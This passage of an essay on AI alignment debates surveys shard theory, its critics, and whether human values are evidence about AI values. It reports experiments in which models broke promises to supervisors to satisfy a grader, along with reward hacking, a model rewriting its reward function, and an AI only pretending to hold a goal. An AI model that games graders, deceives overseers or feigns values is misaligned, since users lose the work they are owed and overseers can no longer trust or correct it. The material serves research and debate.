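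Dai accepted that shards would reject outcomes they could foresee and dislike, but thought they might still make a mistake. Suppose the dogs sleep a lot and can use only six hours of care a day. The weighted sum then gives the dogs six hours and the other shard's goal four, and both shards accept it. Later the agent acquires more dogs, the limit disappears, and the same function gives the dogs all ten hours. Turner's safeguard works only for consequences the shards think of before they commit. He argued that an agent wouldn't spend much effort on situations it didn't expect to meet. That seems sensible if the agent can revise its choice later, but dangerous if the choice is permanent.

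The compromise among an AI's shards might also satisfy the AI's own values while harming people. Dai asked whether an AI's shards would match human ones, including in their relative strength, and if not, why their compromise should be safe for anyone else. Turner's account of the bargain doesn't answer this, because people's interests affect the bargain only through whatever shards training produced. Dai also worried that competition would push AIs to become maximizers before they were ready, much as people struggle to stop their own AI race.

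In another discussion, Dai called utility functions "the only reflectively stable carrier of value that we know of". An agent with a utility function would want to keep it and pass it on to any agent it builds, whereas nobody knows what an agent with some other kind of values would do in the long run. One participant had rejected utility functions for the sake of that same stability, wanting to allow an agent that strictly prefers a gamble between two outcomes to either outcome for certain. Two equally strong shards might well want such a gamble if the agent could build either a kennel or a mine but not both, since tossing a coin would be fair. No expected utility maximizer can have this preference, because the gamble's expected utility is an average of the two outcomes' utilities and can't exceed both. But the losing shard will want to toss again, so the agent must be able to stick to a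 policy it chose before it knew the result.

### The missing middle

Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, thought shard theorists had neglected the most interesting question, which is how rational agents emerge from collections of shards. On *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, Ngo complained that shard theory was "not a theory, or even a hypothesis", and argued that its literal content was close to what many machine learning researchers already assumed, that networks are sets of heuristics. Ngo wanted an account of how simple heuristics combine into subagents, and those into larger ones, with each level more goal-directed than the one below. Ngo thought the theory's advocates had avoided this question because they were so determined to rebut the picture of a utility maximizer.

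Turner pointed to the diamond post and his exchange with Dai as attempts at an answer. He had begun writing about how reflective planning with shards might work, but "got stuck and burned out" before getting past introductory material. He felt he wasn't getting his intuitions across, and that people who didn't seem to understand the idea kept telling him everyone already knew it. More theory also seemed less important to him before he had confirmed that real networks develop several situation-dependent goals, so he turned to experiments such as the maze study.

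Shard theory's vocabulary has stayed in use more than the theory itself. In *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, Betley (2026) proposes describing language models in terms of cognitive patterns, which are computations that influence a model's actions and that particular contexts can activate. One example, taken from Turner, is a pattern that makes an AI grab trash when it sees some. Patterns gain or lose influence through selection, but this doesn't answer Ngo's question about what they combine into.

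### What training does to current models

The o3 study is the best evidence so far on one candidate for a single goal, the approval of whatever grades the model. In the full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues trained two copies of each version of the model on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task, and the other's described a grader that rewards honesty. The researchers used documents because a model might disbelieve such a claim in its prompt or recognize a test. They then gave each copy a coding task it could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

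An early version broke the promise 40% of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded finishing, and 24% when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. A late version did so 87% and 9% of the time. A fixed habit of finishing tasks can't explain that difference, since the late version mostly kept the promise when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. Later versions also followed the grader more on average across 14 coding evaluations, while their choices between other authorities changed comparatively little.

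This may support Ruthenis's view, because a strategy that works in many environments grew stronger. But Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular kind of input. A model might rely on habits of pleasing the user in ordinary chat and think about graders only in tasks that resemble its training. That sounds more like a shard than a wrapper-mind's goal. Their test also can't distinguish a model that seeks approval for its own sake from one that seeks it to protect some other goal, which is the ambiguity Foster had described.

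Turner denies that models cheating on tests refutes his 2022 argument about reward. He distinguishes finding an unintended way to score well, such as writing the expected answers into a program, from trying to increase the reward signal for its own sake. When Anthropic tried to lead a model step by step towards rewriting its own reward function, the model did so in far fewer than 1% of about 33,000 trials. Turner still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't spontaneously produce a system that reliably prefers reward to a completed task. A system would count against this prediction only if it also tried to influence the reward signal itself. His 2022 definition of a reward optimizer didn't require that, so a model that always gave graders what they wanted at its users' expense could fit the old definition without contradicting his current prediction.

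Turner now thinks reward optimization is more likely than he did in 2022. He reasoned then that an agent would form its values before it learned what reward was, just as children come to love their friends long before they learn about the brain. But language models have already been trained on text about reward when reinforcement learning begins, so reinforcement learning can strengthen thoughts about reward from the start.

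A formula from evolutionary biology, the Price equation, shows why this matters. In its simplest form, the change in the average level of a trait is

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄

where z is the trait, w is how strongly selection favours each variant, and w̄ is the average of w. (The full equation has another term, for changes in the trait as it passes on.) A trait that never appears can't vary, so its covariance with success is zero and selection can't spread it. A trait that merely accompanies success will spread. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) demonstrates this with a simple policy that chooses among 16 actions for each of 512 prompts. The reward depended on the quality of an action, and the trait played no part in it, but traits that were correlated with reward became more common and those with a negative correlation became rarer. Turner's 2022 argument relied on the same effect.

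The variety of training tasks affects which strategies gain the most strength. Suppose a developer runs 1,000 training episodes, spread evenly over ten kinds of task. A trick that works in only one kind has 100 chances to gain strength. With 100 kinds, it has ten. A strategy that works everywhere can gain from all 1,000 episodes in either case. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Teun van der Weij and colleagues, 2026) develops a mathematical framework that separates the training pressures behind the spread of a trait, and checks it on several training set-ups and models. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. A toy model in *Physics of RL* gives a similar result. In that model, the rarer reward-seeking thoughts are at the start, the more variety they need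 to dominate, and the boundary for dominance is roughly a straight line when both quantities are on logarithmic scales.

These results support the modest version of Ruthenis's argument, that variety pushes towards general strategies. They give less support to the idea that variety pushes towards the goal the trainers intended. Ruthenis acknowledged that if a set of rewards follows no simpler pattern, the goal it implies is just the reward function. Developers now train models on many unrelated tasks with different graders, so the rewards may well follow no simpler pattern.

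None of this yet amounts to one goal replacing the others. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes the misalignment of current AIs as "still somewhat incoherent", though it increasingly resembles reward-seeking. One answer to the LessWrong question *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?* holds that shard theory describes today's language models fairly well, and animals better than adult humans. Its writer expects greater intelligence and reflection to turn later systems into maximizers, possibly of reward, and suggests delaying that change as one strategy for alignment. The o3 run gives some support to the prediction about reward, but it measured the effect of more training, not what happens when a model reflects on its own values and rewrites them.

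## Whether human values are evidence about AI values

Writers on both sides of these disputes drew conclusions about AI from human examples, such as drinkers, loving parents and people who hate an outgroup. Turner defended this practice in *Humans provide an untapped wealth of evidence about alignment* (July 2022). He credited Pope with the habit behind it, asking how people get past any given difficulty in alignment.

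The argument starts from the observation that some people care about real things, such as their dogs, and not only about the sensations the dogs give them. Something in the way their brains develop must produce that caring, so at least one mechanism for it exists and researchers can study it. Researchers who speculate about idealized agents have no guarantee that a solution exists, since a problem like Yudkowsky's diamond maximizer may have no neat one.

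Turner's argument relies on the fact that people are attached to things outside their own heads. He doesn't say that AI will be kind because people are, and a miser's love of gold would support his argument as well as a mother's love of her child.

One example of the method starts from Yudkowsky's worry that a diamond maximizer might lose track of diamonds when its picture of physics changes. People go through changes like this all the time. A child who learns that dogs consist of atoms still loves the family dog. Some process kept the child's love attached to the dog, and anyone who understood that process would have a clue to solving Yudkowsky's problem. But the process may work only in brains, and it may be so hard to find that the first dangerous AI could arrive while researchers are still looking.

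### Kindness among unequals

Some critics accept that kind people exist but suspect that their kindness depends on roughly equal power. People have selfish reasons to treat others well when those others are about as strong as they are, and an AI far stronger than everyone else would have no such reasons. The defenders answer with cases in which the kind party holds nearly all the power, such as parents looking after infants, owners looking after pets, and animal advocates campaigning for hens that will never repay them.

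Concern for hens is the best of these examples because it is hard to think of an innate drive that is specifically about hens. By contrast, evolution directly favored parents who cared for infants, and people bred dogs for thousands of years to be appealing. But animal advocates are a minority, and many people who adore their dogs eat pigs. A minority is enough for Turner, who needs only a working example to study, though it is less reassuring about how a powerful AI would treat humanity.

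The defenders also reply that picking out the most caring of n people takes log₂ n bits of selection, where each bit halves the field. For a thousand people that is about 10 bits, which is tiny compared with the pressure that training puts on a network. So trainers who knew what to aim for should be able to reach that level of caring, and perhaps well beyond it.

The count of 10 bits starts from the median human, who already has a human brain and human drives. It therefore omits the disputed step of getting from an untrained network to that median.

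The calculation also assumes that the selector can tell who really cares. Suppose caring follows a bell curve and scores on a test of it have a correlation of 0.5 with actual caring. Someone who scores at the one-in-a-thousand level is 3.1 standard deviations above average on the test, but people with that score are on average only 1.55 above in actual caring. About one person in 16 is at least that caring, so 10 bits of selection on the test give only about four bits of selection for caring. Some of the top scorers will only be good at seeming kind, and they would be especially dangerous to trust with great power.

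Extrapolating beyond the human range assumes the trend holds where nobody has observed it. On the same bell curve, 10 bits correspond to 3.1 standard deviations, 20 to 4.8, and 30 to 6.0, which is about one person in a billion, so there are hardly any people beyond that point to check. Extreme caring might be a stronger form of ordinary caring, or it might resemble Ruthenis's kind person who turns utilitarian and commits atrocities.

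### Soares on niceness

In *Niceness is unnatural* (2022), Soares addressed the hope that an AI trained among other agents and rewarded for playing nicely would commonly end up kind. Kind people had more children in the past, presumably because kindness helped them form alliances. Soares pointed out that an AI could form alliances in other ways, such as building a reputation for honesty, making its thinking easy for others to inspect, or merging with its allies.

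Even minds that adopt some of their partners' goals can differ in how many they adopt, how long they stay patient, and which kinds of cheating bother them. Humans have one intricate combination of these traits. Soares thinks a very different mind would have a different combination, and that people probably wouldn't recognize it as niceness.

His main example is empathy. He finds it plausible that people model others with the same machinery they use to model themselves, so that imagining someone else's pain easily causes them pain. But an AI might represent itself and humans in unrelated formats, and could then go through the same training as a person without developing empathy.

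Turner suggested "Niceness is contingent" as a better title, because niceness occurs "often and reliably in nature". This is partly a quibble about wording, but if niceness depends on certain conditions, trainers might be able to supply them.

A commenter on Soares's post, who had reviewed most of the shard theory posts, made this case at more length. The commenter agreed that niceness won't appear by default and that rerunning the selection pressures of human evolution would be doomed, but argued that we can already inspect the design evolution produced in human minds. An engineer could copy what that design does without copying DNA or the need to save calories. If empathy requires modelling others with the circuits one uses for oneself, then that is a design constraint. The commenter expected AI developers to end up with something similar anyway because it is an easy shortcut.

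This answers Soares's point about history better than his point about detail. Engineers need to know which parts of the machinery matter before they can copy it, and nobody has worked that out yet.

Another commenter wanted to avoid the details by having the AI keep people's future options open, whatever they want. A critic objected that the easiest way to give people more options might be to change them into something smarter, with different goals. The commenter replied that it would be easier for a powerful AI to upgrade itself. The critic conceded this but still thought that training might produce an AI that only pretends to have the goal of keeping people's options open.

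### One lifetime or a million years

MIRI's writers often use evolution as a precedent. It selected for reproductive fitness but produced people who use contraception. Yudkowsky has said that this is the only known case of an optimizer producing a mind, and that the mind didn't want what the optimizer selected for.

Turner replied in *Some of my disagreements with List of Lethalities* (2023) that there are billions of other cases, since every child's reward system trains a brain and the adult ends up valuing things other than reward. By MIRI's standard each case is a failure, because the trained mind doesn't want what the training signal measures. But that kind of failure produced everything people care about, so it can't always be a disaster from the resulting mind's point of view.

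Pope had already argued, in *Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI* (August 2022), that learning within a lifetime is the right comparison for AI training. Evolution shaped people's values only indirectly, by adjusting genomes. Those genomes set up a learning algorithm and some reward circuits, and each person then learned values from experience. Training an AI directly adjusts the network that contains its values.

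Pope returned to this in *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023), a reply to a podcast interview. Yudkowsky treats people's liking for ice cream, which their distant ancestors never tasted, as an example of a trained mind going astray in a new environment. Pope argues that people like ice cream because they ate some and their reward circuits responded. He draws a much milder lesson for trainers, which is that they shouldn't reward an AI for things they don't want it to do. He also thinks that trainers have far better control than evolution had, because they can adjust a network's weights directly, and that this helps even if they don't understand how the network works.

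Yudkowsky and Soares have kept to their position. In *Maybe no matter what goal you train on, you get kindness out?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they agree that evolution and the training of networks work very differently, but they consider both unpredictable. They compare traits like curiosity and kindness to swimming. A submarine moves through water without quite swimming, and an AI may likewise find other ways to solve the problems that these traits solve for humans. They also think it may have mattered that early humans lived in tribes and had a limited ability to deceive each other.

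Pope is right that training resembles learning within a lifetime rather than evolution, as Byrnes also pointed out to Soares. But Soares's worry still applies, because a child starts life with evolved reward circuits, while a network starts with whatever reward its developers chose. If kindness depends on the details of the evolved circuits, it still depends on human ancestry.

### What the genes contribute

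The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller objected in October 2022 that shard theory gives genes too small a role. Behaviour geneticists have found that nearly every trait on which people measurably differ is partly heritable. Heritability is the share of the variation in a trait, within some population, that goes with genetic differences:

h² = Var(genes) / Var(trait)

A 2015 analysis of studies covering more than 14 million pairs of twins found that heritability averaged 0.49 across thousands of traits, and that children's home environment typically made little difference. The heritability of political values is about 0.4, and that of intelligence rises from roughly 0.2 in infancy to 0.8 in adulthood. Miller thought this pattern was hard to reconcile with the claim that genes only set up a few crude reward circuits before birth.

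Turner replied that genes can shape values through the reward circuitry, and Pope later gave the same answer on AXRP. A heritability figure includes this route along with every other, so one can't use it to distinguish between them. Reward could also explain why heritability rises with age, because a small difference in what a child finds rewarding has more effect once the child can choose where to go and whom to see.

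Miller's figures make it harder to believe that the innate rewards are few and simple, but they don't refute shard theory. The difficulty is that so many adult values vary with people's genes.

Miller also attacked Turner's claim that the genome can't locate a learned concept, such as death, inside a brain and attach fear to it. By that logic, Miller said, the genome couldn't build a spine either. But a spine isn't learned, and Byrnes explains why that matters in *Two subsystems*, part of an introductory series he revised in January 2026. A dark shape expanding overhead often means that a bird is attacking, and mice have an innate circuit that makes them run from it. The genome can't use the visual cortex as the detector, because the cortex learns from scratch and the genes don't determine in advance which neurons will represent such a shape. The detector has to be in the brainstem, which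 doesn't learn from scratch.

### Byrnes's two subsystems

Byrnes builds this into a general picture of the brain. More than 90% of it by volume, including the cortex, the striatum and the cerebellum, is what he calls the learning subsystem. Genes determine its layout and learning algorithms, but its outputs are useless at first and improve only with experience. The rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is the steering subsystem, which contains innate rules. One rule produces goosebumps in the cold. When the body is undernourished, another causes hunger and starts rewarding the cortex for getting food.

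These rewards are why a squirrel's cortex learns to bury nuts and a person's learns to seek status, though the two learn in much the same way. *The sweet lesson of neuroscience*, an article in the magazine *Asterisk*, describes a similar suggestion its writer made in 2016, that evolution built many specific training signals for different parts of the cortex.

Much of this agrees with shard theory. In the comments on Chan's nine theses, Byrnes said he more or less endorsed the claim that genes can hardwire only rewards, learning algorithms and a few reactions. He and the shard theorists differ over how much depends on particular rewards. The steering subsystem contains no concept of debt or popularity, so how it rewards anything as abstract as loyalty needs explaining.

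Byrnes separates the innate drives that intelligence needs from the others that developers could build into an AI's steering subsystem. A general AI that learns like a brain probably needs curiosity, at least early on, and perhaps an innate tendency to pay attention to people and language. It doesn't need compassion, guilt or a sense of fairness. Byrnes cites high-functioning sociopaths, who understand the world well but seem to lack some of the usual social instincts. Developers could instead reward the AI for increasing a company's bank balance, or for almost anything else they can write down. So he expects brain-like AGI to lack human social drives unless someone works out how those drives operate and persuades developers to include them.

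He doesn't think kindness could come from intelligence alone. In his announcement of the 2026 revision, he notes that if MuZero, a DeepMind program that learns games by reinforcement, always received zero reward, it would act at random forever and never start fighting for justice.

### Approval as a reward

So we need to explain why most people aren't ruthless. Byrnes finds the existing explanations, including shard theory, wrong or unsatisfying, and gives his own in *6 reasons why "alignment-is-hard" discourse seems alien to human intuitions* (2025). He proposes that the human brain has an innate "Approval Reward". When you and your friend Zoe are paying attention to each other and Zoe seems pleased, you get a small reward. The reward then spreads to situations where you only imagine what Zoe would think, so you can feel proud of following a rule when nobody is watching.

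Ordinary reinforcement wouldn't have this effect. If an engineer secretly presses a reward button whenever a robot visibly follows the rules, Byrnes expects the robot to learn something closer to a desire to be seen following them. It could have that desire and still break the rules in private. Approval Reward differs because it responds to a person's thoughts and plans as well as their behaviour.

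Byrnes's account of human motivation undermines some of the human examples in the dispute over reflection. Turner suggested that people overcome their hostility to an outgroup because it conflicts with other strong shards, such as kindness. According to Byrnes, people's wishes about their own desires come mostly from what their friends and idols would admire. If so, someone who gives up a hatred may be responding largely to imagined approval, and an AI without that reward would lack this reason to change.

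But the same account helps Turner elsewhere. Byrnes had worried that an AI might erase some of its desires to become more consistent. He now thinks, tentatively, that an AI without Approval Reward would keep its competing desires and divide its time between them. A utility maximizer can do this too. Let x and y be the hours it gives to two projects, and let its utility be

U = log x + log y

Because of the logarithms, each extra hour on a project adds less than the one before, so the best plan is to split the time equally. The agent has no reason to drop either project, however long it reflects. This supports Turner's claim that a diamond shard and a staple shard could trade, if both desires have diminishing returns.

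Approval Reward may not be robust enough to build into a powerful AI. One reader reported tampering with their own by replacing the person whose approval they imagined with a fictional character they chose. They had been "pathologically selfless" and then began to feel proud of selfish acts. Byrnes also has strong concerns about whether the drive would work in an AGI, and doesn't present it as a solution.

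Byrnes disagrees most sharply with shard theory about upbringing. Turner's diamond plan relies on an early curriculum to instil a value that the AI will later protect. In his 2026 revision, Byrnes advises developers to "mostly forget about the childhood environment". Brain-like AGI would keep learning after release, and he expects it to settle into whatever habits suit its reward function and the real world, much as grown children who move to a distant city often drop what their parents taught them.

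Developers could turn the reward off before that happens. A commenter on Chan's post favoured something like this, observing that people avoid cocaine because they foresee the addiction. An AI might likewise be trained with no chance to seize its reward until it had enough foresight to avoid doing so. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), Byrnes describes this as a choice between two dangers. If reward keeps shaping an AI's desires, it encourages the AI to exploit loopholes in the reward. If the shaping stops early, the AI's desires depend more on accidents of training and on how it extends old concepts to situations its trainers never imagined. Under shard theory, developers would accept the second danger to avoid the first, which makes sense only if the right values form early and last.

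### Models that learn from human text

Byrnes's argument is about AI that gets its motives from reward. Language models are first trained to predict text that people wrote, so they can pick up the habits of people who have Approval Reward without having it themselves. He agrees that they behave somewhat as if they had it. He takes no position on whether this will last, because he doesn't expect language models to become AGI.

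That leaves out the systems that interest most readers, since the leading models go through a great deal of reinforcement learning after they learn to imitate. Human values matter for these models in a way that Turner and Pope's 2022 argument didn't rely on, because the models can copy the results of human development without going through anything like it. A model may write like a kind person because kind people wrote some of its training data, which gives some reason for hope about how it will behave. But reinforcement can then change what the model copied, as it did in the o3 run, where more training made the model more inclined to follow its grader. Byrnes's warning about reward therefore applies more strongly the more of a model's behaviour comes from reinforcement.

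### When an analogy counts as evidence

Ruthenis goes further and argues that current AI of any kind is little evidence about future AI. If shards are only a middle stage, a well-behaved model may not yet have worked out what its shards are for and started pursuing that instead.

Turner counts an analogy as evidence only if the same causal mechanism operates in both cases. The comparison with evolution does badly on this test, for the reasons Pope gave. The comparison between a child and a network does better where both learn by prediction and by strengthening whatever led to reward. If Byrnes is right that children have innate social rewards, the comparison fails for kindness, because a network has no such rewards unless its developers supply them. Learning from human text has no close counterpart in childhood, so we can't use findings about children to predict how well the values a model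 copies from people will hold up.

Today's models are evidence about their successors as long as developers train both in much the same way. To dismiss that evidence, Ruthenis needs a mechanism that future systems will have and present ones lack. The proposed mechanism is that shards merge into one goal, but the last step of that process is still unexplained.
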